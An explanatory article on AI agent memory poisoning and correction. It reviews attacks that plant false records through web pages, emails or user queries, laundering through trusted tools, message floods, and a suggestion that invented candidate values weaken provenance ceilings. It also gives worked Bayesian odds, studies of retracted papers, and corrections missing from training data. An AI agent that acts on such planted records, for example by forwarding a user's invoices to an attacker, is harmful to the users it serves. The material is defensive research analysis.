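# When a trusted source is wrong: keeping an AI agent's memory correctable without opening it to poisoning

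## How agents store what they learn and why they rank sources

An AI agent is a program built around a large language model that can use tools to search the web, read files, send email or run code. The model works on a limited amount of text at a time, called its context window, which is lost when the session ends. To carry information between sessions, developers give the agent a persistent memory, a store of records that it writes in one session and reads in later ones. These records include a user's preferences, the state of a project and findings from earlier searches, along with any errors they contained when they were stored. The agent will keep repeating those errors if it never gives up a stored claim, but if it gives up claims too readily, any stranger can persuade it to abandon true ones.

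Most agent memory systems work in three steps. When a session ends, the system turns its log into one or more records. When a later task arrives, the system searches for relevant records and places them in the context window next to the request. The model then reads both and acts. Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryDojo*, ran five open-source memory systems through this loop for up to sixty tasks in a row. Some of these systems extract short facts, while others keep linked notes on whole sessions or build a graph of people and things.

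A hypothetical agent reviews medical literature for a clinic. In a trusted journal, it reads about a trial which found that half the usual dose of an antibiotic cures an infection as well as the full dose, and it stores the finding. In a later session, it retrieves the finding and writes a summary of treatments for the infection. Later still, it drafts a dosing recommendation from the summary. The store now holds three records, and only the first came from the journal. The other two are derived memories, which the agent wrote from earlier ones.

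*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) divides long-term memory into three kinds: facts, including preferences and policies; experiences, meaning past actions and their outcomes; and procedures, meaning sequences of steps that the agent can load and follow again. Many agents also summarize their history when the context window fills up or the session closes, and these summaries can contain any of the three. A plan such as the dosing recommendation is closest to a procedure. An error in a procedure does more damage than an error in a fact, because the agent carries out a procedure instead of just consulting it.

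Sometimes a user tells the agent to remember something. Otherwise the model selects what to keep when following a standing instruction to save whatever seems relevant, compressing a long history, or turning a finished task into a reusable skill. Dash and colleagues found that agents typically store these selections without checking them first.

### Memory poisoning

Memory poisoning means getting false or harmful content into an agent's memory so that the agent relies on it later. The attacker doesn't need direct access to the memory and can plant the content in a web page or email that the agent reads while working.

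Yang and colleagues give the example of an email that falsely says the user wants outgoing invoices forwarded to a certain address. An agent without memory that acts on the email leaks one invoice. An agent with memory may save the instruction as a user preference and forward every invoice from then on, long after the email has left its context window. A false record therefore has to be stored only once to do harm repeatedly. In all five systems, Yang and colleagues also saw agents act on a poisoned record and then write up what they had done, which stored the planted instruction again in new records. They suggest that several such records together can make the instruction look like an established requirement.

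An attacker can poison an agent's memory with plain false statements that contain no instructions. In *Utility Under Attack*, Karunanidhi (2026) planted statements such as a note that a user has 15 Spotify playlists when the true number is 20. A filter that looks for hidden commands would miss such a note. False notes amounting to 1.2% of the memory store cut accuracy on LongMemEval, a standard test of memory over long conversations, from 85% to 30%.

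Early research assumed the attacker had considerable access. *AgentPoison* (Chen, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) let the attacker insert records directly into an agent's memory or knowledge base, where they had no effect until a request contained a chosen trigger phrase. Later papers often quote the abstract's success rate of over 80%. The body of the paper gives 82% for retrieving the planted records and 63% for the whole attack, from request to harmful result, with fewer than 0.1% of records poisoned.

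*Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes MINJA, an attack that doesn't need direct access to the agent's memory. The attacker is an ordinary user whose queries lead the agent to write the bad record itself, for example that one patient's data is now stored under another patient's number. On average, the attack planted its records 98.2% of the time and steered later answers 76.8% of the time. It requires a memory that many users share.

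The attack seems to succeed less often when the memory already holds legitimate records. In *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, Devarangadi Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026) repeated it on a medical-records agent whose memory held six such records, two of them about the targeted patient. With GPT-4o-mini, the success rate fell from 62% to 6.67%. They tested only one pair of patients, so the exact numbers are weak evidence, but they plausibly suggest that legitimate records compete with the false one for a place in the search results. A true correction would face the same competition in a memory full of records that repeat the error.

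Later in 2026, *Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models and measured the steps of an attack separately. It hid the payload in documents that a user might ask an assistant to read. GPT-5.5 stored the false memory in up to 99.8% of trials. Claude Sonnet 4.6 stored only 6.5% of the memories aimed at later actions when it controlled its own memory. Once such a memory was in the model's context, the six models tested acted on it in 60–89% of cases when the task was related to the memory and 6–17% when it was not. A false record about an antibiotic is therefore most likely to cause harm when somebody asks about that antibiotic.

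An agent's vulnerability to poisoning depends on the design of its memory as well as on its model. Dash and colleagues ran 3,240 test cases on two agents, OpenClaw and Hermes, both running the same language model. OpenClaw stored the poison in 34.25% of its cases and Hermes in 66.67%. Of the stored items, 17.40% influenced a later session in OpenClaw and 64.70% in Hermes. Hermes saves more freely and loads its memory into every new session, while OpenClaw reads its memory only when the agent runs a search. Saving freely and loading memory into every session make an agent easier to poison, but they also help it remember, so a designer cannot simply turn them off.

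Yang and colleagues tested different memory systems on the same agent tasks. Across 93 sequences of related tasks, one poisoned tool result near the start changed later behaviour in 15% to 46% of runs, depending on the system, before any tuning of the attack. When the memory already held around fifty sessions of harmless conversation, the poison still reached later tasks in four of the five systems.

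*A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) groups the literature by stage in a memory record's life: writing, storage, retrieval, use, sharing and deletion. It does this because an attack may begin on a web page and end in a tool call weeks later, and a defence that inspects one exchange at a time cannot see both events.

### Three signals for weighing a claim

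When two records conflict, the system needs a way to choose between them. Without checking the facts, it can choose based on when each claim arrived, how it is worded and where it came from.

The simplest rule is to keep the newest claim. This works when a user changes jobs, but it also lets an attacker replace a true claim by making a false one later. *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (Singh, 2026) compares this rule with Nous, a memory that stores a probability for each possible value of a fact and updates it with every new statement. The newest-claim rule did just as well on ordinary conversations, because the test questions rarely depended on conflicting statements. Singh then wrote 60 scenarios in which the answers did depend on them. The rule got every clean change right, but only 25% of the cases where reliable and unreliable statements conflicted.

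Wording can help an agent judge reliability, up to a point, because people say "I think" or "if I recall" when they are unsure and "confirmed" when they are sure. With weights drawn from such phrases, Nous scored 100% on the four realistic kinds of scenario. It scored zero on a fifth kind, where Singh had the speaker hedge the true value and assert the false one. Singh also wrote poison in an authoritative style, and the system gave it a mean reliability of 0.96, against 0.25 for hedged phrasing. Because Singh wrote both the poison and the scorer, the test doesn't measure how well deployed defences would work, but it does show that whoever writes the text controls this reliability signal.

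Some defences judge a record by both its content and its age. Devarangadi Sunil and colleagues scored each record by checking its content, then lowered the score over time. They had trouble setting the threshold because a strict one blocked every entry and a lax one missed subtle attacks. The scores of honest records also fall with age, along with those of false ones.

The remaining option is provenance, the record of which channel or source a memory came from. Designers turned to it because attackers usually can't control which channel their text arrives through, even when they control its wording and timing. Text on a scraped web page, for example, does not arrive as a message from the user. Provenance is also easy to record, since the system can label a memory on arrival without judging what it claims. In Karunanidhi's system, Aegis, the user's messages and the system's own configuration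 rank high, while tool output, web content and messages from other agents rank low. A sender may lower its own rank but never raise it. Singh goes further and uses the source to set a provenance ceiling, the most weight a claim can get however confidently it is worded. Both approaches depend on the label staying attached, and it can be lost through laundering, as when a trusted tool repeats a scraped page. Someone also has to rank the sources, and Singh's tests took the ranks as given.

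A source label does not show whether a claim is true, because it is assigned without checking the claim. Karunanidhi states that an untrusted memory may be accurate and an internal one wrong. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of ways to record what agents do, draws a related distinction between what influenced an action and what supports it. A false memory can cause an action without justifying it. In the hypothetical clinic, a flawless record of origins would trace the half-dose recommendation back through the summary to the journal, but the journal could still be wrong.

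### Four events behind one message

Suppose the journal retracts the paper, but the agent receives no notice. Weeks later, while looking up something else, it reads on a blog that the half-dose finding no longer stands. The agent's designers rank journals above blogs.

The blog post is a correction, which here means any message that a stored claim is wrong or no longer holds, whether or not the message is true. The agent has only the post to go on, and four different events could lie behind it:

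- The world changed. The bacteria have become resistant, and half the dose no longer cures the infection. The trial was right at the time.
- The source was wrong. The trial's analysis contained an error, and half the dose never worked as well as the full one. The journal's editors may not have noticed, or may not have acted yet.
- The source withdrew its claim. The journal has taken the paper back; for a published paper such a withdrawal is a retraction.
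- Someone is lying about one of these. The finding stands, and a seller of the drug would like clinics to go on buying full doses.

All four cases look the same in a plain store, which holds an older record from a journal and a newer one from a blog that contradicts it, but they need different handling. If the world has changed, the old record is still true of its own time. Lin and colleagues give the example of a former policy, which an auditor may need even though nobody should follow it today. If the trial was wrong, the finding was already false when the agent stored it, and the summary and the recommendation inherited the error.

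A withdrawal removes the journal's backing but does not prove the finding false, since authors may withdraw a result that is true but that they can no longer document. It is also the easiest of the four to check, because the agent can look for a notice from the journal without needing a view on antibiotics. If the agent is told a lie, it should leave the old records alone. The lie could be an invented retraction, but someone with an interest in half doses could also deny a real one.

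None of the three signals (recency, wording and source) distinguishes these four cases. A newest-wins rule would accept the blog post in all four. A rule based on wording would judge the post by its prose style. Ranking by source would keep the stored journal finding every time, even after the journal had retracted it.

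## How a ceiling on source trust blocks a true correction

An agent's memory can give low-ranked messages a little weight, so that enough of them together can change a belief. This design is milder than always siding with the higher-ranked source, and Singh's memory, Nous, uses it. Nous follows a published formula, so anyone can calculate when a true correction will succeed. Such a correction often fails, and in some cases it makes the agent more confident in the error.

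### How Nous updates a belief

Nous stores one belief for each attribute of each person or thing. A belief is a list of candidate values with probabilities that add up to 1. In one of Singh's examples, a person's employer is Sarvam AI with probability 0.87, Google with 0.08 and "unknown" with 0.05. In the hypothetical clinic, the attribute could be whether half the usual dose works as well as the full one, and the candidate values would be "yes" and "no".

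A language model turns each incoming message into a thing, an attribute and a value. If the value is new, Nous adds it to the list of candidates with a very small probability and scales the other probabilities down. It then updates the whole list by Bayes' rule, treating the message's reliability r, a number between 0 and 1, as the chance that the message states the true value. Nous multiplies the stated value's probability by r and every other candidate's probability by an equal share of 1 − r, then rescales them all to add up to 1.

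Suppose the agent starts with "yes" and "no" at 0.5 each, then reads "yes" in the journal with a reliability of 0.9. Multiplying by 0.9 for "yes" and 0.1 for "no" gives 0.45 and 0.05, which rescale to 0.9 and 0.1. A second "yes" message with the same reliability raises "yes" to about 0.988.

The update's accuracy depends on the values of r. Singh tested it on invented sequences of conflicting statements. When every message had the same r, Nous scored 67.1%, while a rule that always keeps the newest claim scored 73.5%. When r matched each source's actual trustworthiness, Nous scored 100% and the newest-claim rule scored 74.3%.

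Singh first took r from the wording of each message, which is how confidently phrased poison came to earn a mean score of 0.96. One of the planted claims read "Confirmed: the database is now MongoDB, verified". To stop such wording from earning trust, Singh put a ceiling on the score:

reliability = min(provenance, content)

Here "content" is the score for a claim's wording, and "provenance" is a fixed score for the channel it came through. If the designers score scraped web pages at 0.2, the MongoDB claim counts at 0.2 when it comes from a scraped page, and no wording can raise that. Wording can still lower the result. A hedged remark with a content score of 0.25 counts at 0.25 even on the most trusted channel.

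### What the ceiling stops and what it costs

Singh tested the ceiling with a simulated flood. Four trusted messages established a true value, and an attacker then used a channel ranked 0.2 to send up to 50 messages asserting a false one. Singh ran 400 trials for each combination of memory rule and flood size. The attack never succeeded against the memory with the ceiling. It always succeeded, even with a single message, against a memory that keeps the newest claim and against one that uses only a claim's wording. A memory that keeps the majority claim resisted three false messages but failed in every trial with ten. When Singh let the false messages count as much as the trusted ones, the attack succeeded in every trial, so the protection came from the source ranks and not from the Bayesian arithmetic.

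Singh reports that the protection holds against any number of messages when the channel's trust is 0.5 or less, but fails above about 0.55.

The ceiling lowers accuracy when the low-ranked message is the true one. Singh reran the scenarios that contain conflicting statements and sent the true correction through a channel ranked 0.3. Average accuracy fell from 100% to 54%. It was 88% where conflicts were sparse and 21% where there was a lot of noise. Singh notes that the same mechanism blocks both poison and corrections, and that the only difference is whether the blocked message is true.

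Both effects also appeared in a small coding assistant that worked on one code repository. A false web claim that the project had moved to MongoDB fooled the assistant when its memory kept and retrieved everything, but not when it used Nous. When the low-ranked message was a genuine correction, the assistant answered correctly with the simpler memory and incorrectly with Nous.

These experiments are good evidence about the rule but weak evidence about deployed agents. Singh supplied the source ranks, so the experiments did not test whether a real system could assign them correctly. The statements were synthetic, and the flood test used only the belief arithmetic, with no language model or search step. The 54% accuracy also depends on how many false statements Singh put into each scenario, so it is not an estimate of how often a working agent would miss a correction.

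The defence also needs a way to track laundered content, which Singh describes but did not build. The attack succeeded every time the false messages passed through a trusted tool and took on its rank, but never when Singh marked them down to the rank of their original source. Marking down would also lower a true correction to a blog's rank if a trusted medical database had picked it up from that blog.

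Louck (2026), in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, treats laundering as the central problem. An agent can strip a claim of its origin by summarizing it, a trusted tool can repeat it, and an attacker can plant several copies that look like agreement. Louck checked every reachable state of a small model of agent memory and found that a defence fails if it judges a record by its content or by a history that laundering can rewrite. Binding the origin to the record when it is written prevents this failure, assuming the system labels every channel correctly.

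### Four wrong messages and one true correction

Singh reports accuracy but not the odds behind it. The calculations that follow apply Singh's formula to cases the paper does not work through.

An agent starts undecided between two candidates, "yes" and "no". The odds for "yes", which are its probability divided by the probability of "no", are therefore 1 to 1. With two candidates, a message of reliability r multiplies the odds for the value it states by r/(1 − r), so a message of reliability 0.9 multiplies them by 9.

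The agent now receives four messages wrongly saying that half the dose works, each through a channel trusted at 0.9. The odds in favor of that claim become 9 × 9 × 9 × 9, or 6,561 to 1. Then a single true correction arrives.

| Reliability of the correction | Effect on the odds for the truth | Odds for the error afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | multiplied by 3/7 | 15,309 to 1 |
| 0.5 | none | 6,561 to 1 |
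| 0.6 | multiplied by 1.5 | 4,374 to 1 |
| 0.9 | multiplied by 9 | 729 to 1 |

At a reliability of 0.3, the correction strengthens the error. Under the formula, a source with that reliability is wrong seven times out of ten, so a "no" from the blog moves the agent towards "yes". More blog posts with the same true message would move it further in the wrong direction.

At a trust of 0.6, each correction helps, but overturning the error takes 22 of them. At 0.9, a correction counts as much as each original message, yet one correction still leaves odds of 729 to 1 in favor of the error. Four such corrections in total would bring the agent to even odds, and a fifth would make it favor the truth. The agent is therefore hard to correct partly because of the ceiling and partly because of the certainty it built up while the trusted source was wrong.

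Nous could reduce this certainty with a feature that makes a belief's probabilities drift towards being equal when nothing has updated it for some time. Once they have drifted a tenth of the way, the odds of 6,561 to 1 shrink to about 19 to 1, and eight corrections at 0.6 are enough instead of 22. But true beliefs drift in the same way, so eight lies at 0.6 would also be enough to overturn a true belief that had gone without an update for as long. The blog post at 0.3 still counts in the wrong direction despite the drift. None of Singh's evaluations used this feature.

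### The break-even point depends on the number of candidates

Singh's bound of 0.5 holds only when a belief has two candidate values. In the paper's update rule, a message supports the value it states when the source's reliability, r, is larger than the share each other candidate receives. With n candidates, that share is (1 − r)/(n − 1), so r must be greater than 1/n. The break-even reliability is 0.5 for two candidates, about 0.33 for three and 0.25 for four.

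The same condition appears in older work on merging databases. Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava (2015), in *Data Fusion*, call a source good if it gives the true value more often than any particular false one. With one true value and n false ones, the source's accuracy must be above 1/(1 + n), which is again one divided by the number of candidates.

The reported failure point of about 0.55 fits the two-candidate case. If the four trusted messages count at 0.9, fifty false ones overturn them once the channel's trust passes 0.544. With five hundred false messages, the limit would drop to about 0.504. The zero success rate at 0.2 also follows from the formula, because with two candidates, each false message at that trust level strengthens the true belief.

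Adding a third candidate changes the outcome, and the example of the person's employer already has three, counting "unknown". With three candidates and everything else as before, 41 false messages on a channel ranked 0.4 would overturn the four trusted ones, whereas no number of them would with two candidates. With ten candidates, even a channel ranked 0.2 is above break-even, and 22 false messages on it are enough. Nous adds every new value to the list of candidates, so an attacker may be able to lower the break-even point just by mentioning invented values.

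A longer list makes each message more persuasive because the formula assumes that mistaken sources spread their errors evenly over all the false values. Ten honest but careless sources are unlikely to agree on one of ten values by accident. Attackers can easily coordinate on a false value, so their agreement should not get this extra weight.

Once the list grows to four candidates, the blog post's correction at 0.3 starts to count in the right direction, but only slightly. The longer list also gives the four wrong messages more weight, and it would take 53 corrections at 0.3 to overturn them.

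The backwards effect at low reliability occurs because one number represents both how much is known about a source and how often it is right. A designer who ranks blogs at 0.3 probably means that little is known about them, but in the formula, 0.3 means that blogs are usually wrong, which is a stronger claim. Hedged wording causes the same problem. If a doctor writes "I think half the dose may not be enough" on the most trusted channel and the hedge lowers the score to 0.25, a two-candidate belief moves away from what the doctor said, even though people who hedge don't usually mean the opposite.

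It also allows an attack that Singh's flood did not test. With two candidates, each message on a 0.2 channel divides the odds for the value it states by four. Seven such messages repeating the truth would overturn a true belief that rests on four trusted messages at 0.9. Seven honest web pages would have the same effect without any attacker.

*Coherence, Belief Expansion and Bayesian Networks* suggests a partial fix. It models sources that are better than a randomizer but short of fully reliable, and a report from a randomizer leaves belief unchanged. A memory could follow it by keeping r at or above 1/n unless there is evidence that a source is wrong more often than chance. The flood at 0.2 would still fail, because each false message would have no effect. The blog post would have no effect either. The odds would stay at 6,561 to 1 instead of rising to 15,309 to 1, but the correction would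 still be blocked.

It would be unwise to leave this discount to the language model. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues, 2026) tested two small models on four-option multiple-choice questions, each with a hint from a predictor of stated accuracy. A predictor that is right 25% of the time is no better than chance, so its hint should have no effect, and a hint from a worse predictor should make the models less likely to choose the hinted answer. Both models moved towards the hinted answer even when the stated accuracy was 25% or 0%. Under Bayes' rule, raising the stated accuracy from 5% to 95% should increase the hint's effect by 5.89 units of log-odds, but the increase was 1.46 in one model and 0.40 in the other. These models had only a few billion parameters, and larger ones may do better. For models like these, putting a "low trust" label next to a retrieved memory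 is a poor substitute for computing the discount in code.

### Taking evidence out instead of voting against it

In the two-candidate example, suppose the correction at 0.9 is a retraction from the journal itself. If Nous counts it as one opposing message, the odds for the error fall to 729 to 1. Whether those odds are right depends on where the four original messages came from.

If the four messages reported four separate trials and the journal has retracted one, three trials still support the half dose. The odds should be 9 × 9 × 9, or 729 to 1, and the opposing vote happens to give the right result. But the four messages could instead be the journal article, its abstract in a medical database, a press release and a treatment guideline that cites the article, in which case all four rest on one trial. Once the journal retracts the article, nothing supports the half dose, and the odds should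 return to 1 to 1.

In that case the agent was also far too confident before the retraction. Four reports of one trial should have counted roughly once, for odds of 9 to 1. *Data Fusion* shows how repetition misleads a memory that counts votes. In its example, five sources list the employers of five researchers, and two sources copy from a third. The majority answer is wrong for three of the five researchers, although one source has all of them right. The paper's method uses shared mistakes as evidence of copying, because independent sources seldom make the same one. An agent would need a check like this, or a record of who cited whom, to distinguish four reports of one trial from reports of four separate trials.

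*Retractions* (Gonçalves, Libgober and Willis, 2025) gives a general form of the rule. If a retraction discloses that an earlier observation was pure noise, and someone picked that observation for checking without regard to whether it was true, belief should be the same as if the observation had never arrived. A new observation pointing the other way has the same effect only when its weight exactly cancels that of the old one. The two weights cancel in the case of the four separate trials because the trial and the vote both count at 0.9.

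With more than two candidates, recording a retraction as an opposing vote can also create evidence that no source provided. Suppose the infection may need half the dose, three quarters of it or all of it. One journal message at 0.9 puts "half" ahead of each of the others by 18 to 1. If the memory records the retraction as a vote for the full dose, "half" and "full" become equally likely, and both remain ahead of "three quarters" by 18 to 1, even though the journal published nothing against three quarters. Removing the original message instead makes all three equally likely again, as they were before the trial.

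Journals don't pick papers to check at random, so a real retraction can carry more information than removing the paper captures. If an editor has examined all four trials and retracted only one, the other three deserve somewhat more trust than before. A retraction notice may also report that a corrected analysis favours the full dose, which the memory should add as new evidence after removing the old. Removal is still the better starting point because it doesn't require guessing why the journal acted.

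People find this kind of update hard. Gonçalves and colleagues put a "truth ball", either blue or yellow, into a box with two blue and two yellow "noise balls". Participants saw the colours of several draws and estimated the colour of the truth ball. Sometimes they then learned that an earlier draw had been a noise ball. They changed their estimates about 50% less than they did after a new draw that carried the same information. Gonçalves and colleagues favour the explanation that learning a draw was noise is more complex to process, because people must also recall the ball's colour to use that information.

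A memory that keeps only its current odds cannot do this kind of recall, because 6,561 to 1 does not show which messages produced it. Nous logs the probabilities before and after each update and the text behind it, but the log entry has no field for the source. Finding every update based on the journal would mean searching the text.

Removing retracted messages also makes a forged retraction more useful to an attacker. A false vote at 0.9 lowers the agent's odds from 6,561:1 to 729:1, while an accepted false retraction can remove all four messages. A system that lets retractions do this has to confirm that they came from the original source.

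### Why channel and wording cannot settle the matter

Better numbers might seem to solve the problem. A designer could raise the blog's rank, improve the scoring of wording or replace the minimum with some other way of combining the two. A short argument shows why none of this would be enough:

1. A false message and a true correction can arrive through the same channel in the same words.
2. A rule that uses only channel and wording treats two such messages alike.
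3. So a rule that rejects the false message and accepts the true correction must use some further information.

One example is enough to prove the claim about shared channels and words, and the blog post provides it. The post might read, "The half-dose trial no longer stands, because its analysis was wrong." An honest statistician or a dishonest seller of the drug could write this sentence. Karunanidhi's results suggest that such pairs of honest and dishonest messages are easy to produce, because a four-stage filter that caught 83% of hidden instructions refused none of 360 plainly worded false memories.

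Moving to a more trusted channel does not solve the problem. Some memory systems attach a cryptographic signature to each entry, but *Proof-of-Execution Memory* (2026) points out that a signature proves only that an authorized component wrote the entry. That component can still pass on an honest mistake, or an attacker can take it over and use it to sign false entries.

The argument does not apply to poison that tells the agent what to do, because the wording helps identify it. *Forget to Improve* (2026) describes a memory that demotes external entries that read like instructions but admits genuine insights from the same kind of source. Poisoning from one agent to another succeeded about 3% of the time with the memory's trust score and more than 60% of the time without it. An attacker can avoid this filter by planting a false fact instead of a command.

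The agent can also check some corrections without trusting their source. *Epistemic Constitutionalism* (2026) separates testimony, which a listener has to take on trust, from claims such as mathematical proofs, which anyone can inspect. If the blog post says only that the analysis was wrong, the agent has nothing to check. But if it shows that the percentages in the trial's table don't match the patient counts printed beside them, the agent can redo the division, whoever wrote the post.

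The rule treats both messages alike almost by definition, since the same inputs give the same output. Adding randomness doesn't help, because a rule that accepts such messages at random 30% of the time will accept 30% of the lies along with 30% of the true corrections. Checking the memory's existing contents doesn't help either, because the store holds the same journal finding whether or not the blogger is honest. *SuperLocalMemory* (2026) lists content that contradicts established facts as a sign of an attack, but every true correction of an established error has this feature too.

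A language model may know some pharmacology and find the half-dose result implausible. It can then tell the messages apart, but only by using knowledge that is in neither the channel nor the wording, which supports the conclusion. A source's track record is also outside the channel and the wording. *Interpretive Blindness* (2021) warns that background assumptions about which testimony to believe can block straightforward corrections. It proposes keeping those assumptions open to revision, for example based on how accurate a source's predictions turn out to be or how well other sources agree with it. A track record can also mislead, since an attacker can behave well for months before planting a lie.

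The agent can also get information from outside the message in other ways. *MemShield* checks whether entries in a batch share writers or arrived in a sudden burst, which can expose a coordinated attack. This clue is imperfect because a real retraction may also set off a burst of posts on the same day. Louck asks for either agreement between independent trusted sources or a fresh approval from the user before an untrusted claim can drive an important action. The agent could also look for a notice on the journal's own site.

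Source ceilings may still be worth using despite this argument. If a channel carries a hundred lies for every true correction, discounting everything from it will prevent far more errors than it causes. Channel and wording may also help distinguish many true messages from false ones, even though they cannot distinguish a matched pair. Further information does not guarantee a right answer, because an attacker may be able to fake that too.

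The argument also leaves open what the agent should do with a message it cannot judge. Instead of accepting or discarding the blog post, the agent can keep it, leave the odds unchanged, and check whether the journal has withdrawn the trial. That check works only if withdrawals are recorded where the agent can find them.

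## What retracted papers show about corrections that do not arrive

Scientific journals publicly announce when they withdraw a paper, so researchers can track how it is used afterward. Other papers keep citing it, usually without mentioning the withdrawal, and medical reviews keep including its results. Copies also end up in the text that developers use to train language models. In most of these cases, the correction probably never reached the people and programs relying on the paper. Singh measured a different failure, in which a correction arrives but the memory gives it too little weight.

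### What a retraction is and where the notice appears

A retraction is a notice published by a journal or its publisher. The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), whose guidelines many journals follow, describes it as a way to alert readers that an article is so flawed that they can't rely on its findings. According to *Amending the Scientific Record*, a guide from the publisher MDPI, the journal must make the notice free to read and link it to the original article. The article should stay online with a label marking it as retracted.

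Xu, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the impact of trial retractions on the healthcare evidence ecosystem*, examined 1,330 retracted clinical trials. Journals had initiated 85% of the retractions and authors 9.2%. The median delay between publication and retraction was 21 months, so an agent that stored such a trial when it came out could have relied on it for nearly two years before it was retracted.

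Journals also retract papers for reasons other than false findings. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (Gracia, 2026) tallied the reasons for about 12,650 retractions. The notices cited errors or unreliable results in 27% of cases, plagiarism in 11% and duplicate publication in 10%, and a notice could give several reasons. In its 2025 guidelines, COPE also tells journals to retract a paper when they cannot verify who wrote it, according to Retraction Watch's *New COPE retraction guidelines address paper mills, third parties, and more*.

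The news site Retraction Watch keeps the largest public database of retractions. It held about 52,900 records in October 2024, when Contreras-Muñoz, Zahn-Muñoz and colleagues (2025) used it for *Analysis of Retractions in Nursing from Publications Between 2000 and 2024*, which estimates that journals retract 3.4 of every 10,000 nursing articles. An agent can query such a database, but most readers look up papers elsewhere, where retraction labels are inconsistent. *Continued use of retracted papers* (Hsiao and Schneider, 2022) describes an audit of 150 retracted papers across several databases. PubMed, the main public index of biomedical research, labelled all 150 as retracted, while CINAHL, an index for nursing and related professions, labelled none. On the publishers' own sites, 88% of the PDFs had a label.

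### Authors keep citing retracted papers

Hsiao and Schneider also carried out the largest study of what authors write when they cite a retracted paper. They collected the sentences and table entries in open-access articles that cited any of the 7,813 retracted papers in PubMed. To leave out articles already in press when the notice appeared, they counted only citations published after the calendar year of the retraction, which left 13,252 passages.

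Hsiao and Schneider then checked whether the citing authors seemed to know about the retraction. They searched each passage for words such as "retracted", "withdrawn" and "error", searched the five sentences on either side for the first two, and checked whether the article also cited the retraction notice. After reading the matches by hand, they found that 722 passages, or 5.4%, were in articles that acknowledged the retraction. This method will miss some unusual wording, but probably not enough to change the overall finding.

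Authors who openly acknowledged a retraction seldom relied on the retracted paper. Of the 722 passages that acknowledged one, 453 cited the paper as related work, often as part of a field's history, and 62 used it as an example of bad science. Only 20 used something from the paper, and another 10 reported results that agreed with it. This suggests that many of the other authors who cited retracted papers would have dropped them if they had known.

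An author who doesn't mention a retraction may still know about it, though. Bar-Ilan and Halevi (2017), in *Post retraction citations in context*, read 238 documents that cited retracted articles and found that the vast majority did so approvingly, although the publisher's site displayed a clear notice. The citing authors may have ignored the notice, or they may never have returned to the site after downloading the article. We can't tell which from citation counts.

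Other fields show similar rates. *Citations of microRNA Biomarker Articles That Were Retracted* (Zhu, Jia and Leung, 2024) examined 887 retracted papers on microRNAs, small molecules that researchers study as possible signs of disease. Of the 792 papers that had been cited, 621 were cited after retraction, a total of 6,327 times. In a random sample of 478 citing articles, only 19 mentioned the retraction.

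Some of those 478 articles were probably in press when the notice came out, since Zhu and colleagues counted from the day of the retraction. Hsiao and Schneider quote a median of 224 days from submission to publication in medical journals. But 208 of the articles appeared a year or more after the retraction, so publishing delays cannot explain all of them. *Retracted publications and their citation in dental literature* allowed more time by excluding citations from the year of the retraction and the year after it. Of the 530 remaining citations, 475 still treated the retracted data as reliable.

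In a preregistered study, Gracia randomly sampled 400 papers from all fields that had been retracted at least two years earlier. OpenAlex, an open index of scholarly works, contained 397 of them. Of these, 212 (53%) had at least one citation from a work published a year or more after the retraction. There were 2,210 of these late citations, but 637 went to a single paper and the median paper had one. A few famous papers can therefore make the average look much worse than the typical case. OpenAlex had marked 392 of the 397 as retracted, so anyone who checked there could have seen that those papers were retracted.

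Gracia also tried to measure how the later works used the retracted papers, but this part failed its quality control. Gracia could confirm only 24 of 32 citations, short of the required 28, mainly because publishers' sites blocked the AI model that was reading them. None of the 24 mentioned the retraction, and 15 relied on the retracted paper's results. Gracia presents these as individual cases, and they can't support a general estimate.

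It is less clear whether retraction reduces citations at all. Zhu and colleagues conclude that it doesn't, because the retracted papers gathered about as many later citations as similar papers from the same journals. But their data suggest some effect, since the retracted papers had lower odds of receiving more citations after retraction than before (odds ratio 0.62). In *Characteristics of retracted articles in ophthalmology*, the median number of citations fell from four before retraction to one after. Part of that fall may be due to ageing, since unretracted papers also stop attracting citations over time.

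The ophthalmology study also found a median of one late citation both for papers with "retraction" in the title and for papers without it. This is surprising if authors check a paper's current title before citing it, but less so if they work from a file or reference list they saved earlier.

Publicity seems to help more. In 1998, Andrew Wakefield and colleagues published a paper in *The Lancet* linking the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine to autism. The journal retracted it partly in 2004 and fully in 2010. *Assessment of Citations of the Retracted Article by Wakefield et al* found that 38.2% of citing works from 2005 to 2010 noted the partial retraction, while 71.7% of those from 2011 to 2018 noted either the partial or the full retraction. The full retraction was also a stronger statement than the partial one, so publicity may not explain the whole increase. Both shares are still far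 above 5.4%, but few retractions make the news.

### Corrected errors in training data

Developers of language models collect text in bulk and can easily miss a correction published on a separate page. Gracia looked for retracted papers in peS2o, a public collection of scientific papers for training language models. Gracia matched 38,422 retracted papers by title and year and estimated that about 12,229 of them, roughly one in three, were in the collection. In a checked sample of 145 papers, the collection contained no mention of the retraction for 115 (79%).

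The matching failed its first check, in which 25 of 30 matches were correct. Gracia kept the rule, checked 150 new matches, found 145 correct and lowered the estimate to account for the other five. The estimate's exact value therefore matters less than its rough size, which would be large even if the matching were somewhat worse.

The same thing happens outside science. When the European Union finds an error in a published law, it issues a corrigendum, a separate notice of what the text should say, and leaves the original publication unchanged. Gracia searched for the corrected passages in EurlexResources, a collection of EU law for training models. Of the 2,082 corrections the search could test, 1,989 (95.5%) were missing, and the collection still had the erroneous wording. For example, in the French text of one directive, companies must keep certain records for "at least one year", when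 the correct period is two years.

In a random sample of 100 of these errors, Gracia classified 46 as serious, meaning that they changed things like a figure, the responsible authority or who the law applies to. The number falls to 20 without corrections to a law's scope, the most debatable category. The 95.5% figure also needs some caution, because the search failed its first control with 24 of 30 correct and Gracia then changed the rule. The new rule was correct in all 30 cases in a fresh sample.

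Gracia found fewer errors in general web text. At least 124 of 1,764 corrected EU errors appeared there, though a further control reduced the count to about 116. Of the original 124, 113 were on sites that the EU doesn't run and so cannot correct. For Internet standards, which specify how networked software should behave, 60 of 2,321 officially verified errors still appeared in a sample of web pages. One gives the code for a setting as 51 when it should be 53. But counting from the last update of each correction instead of the first report leaves only two of these cases.

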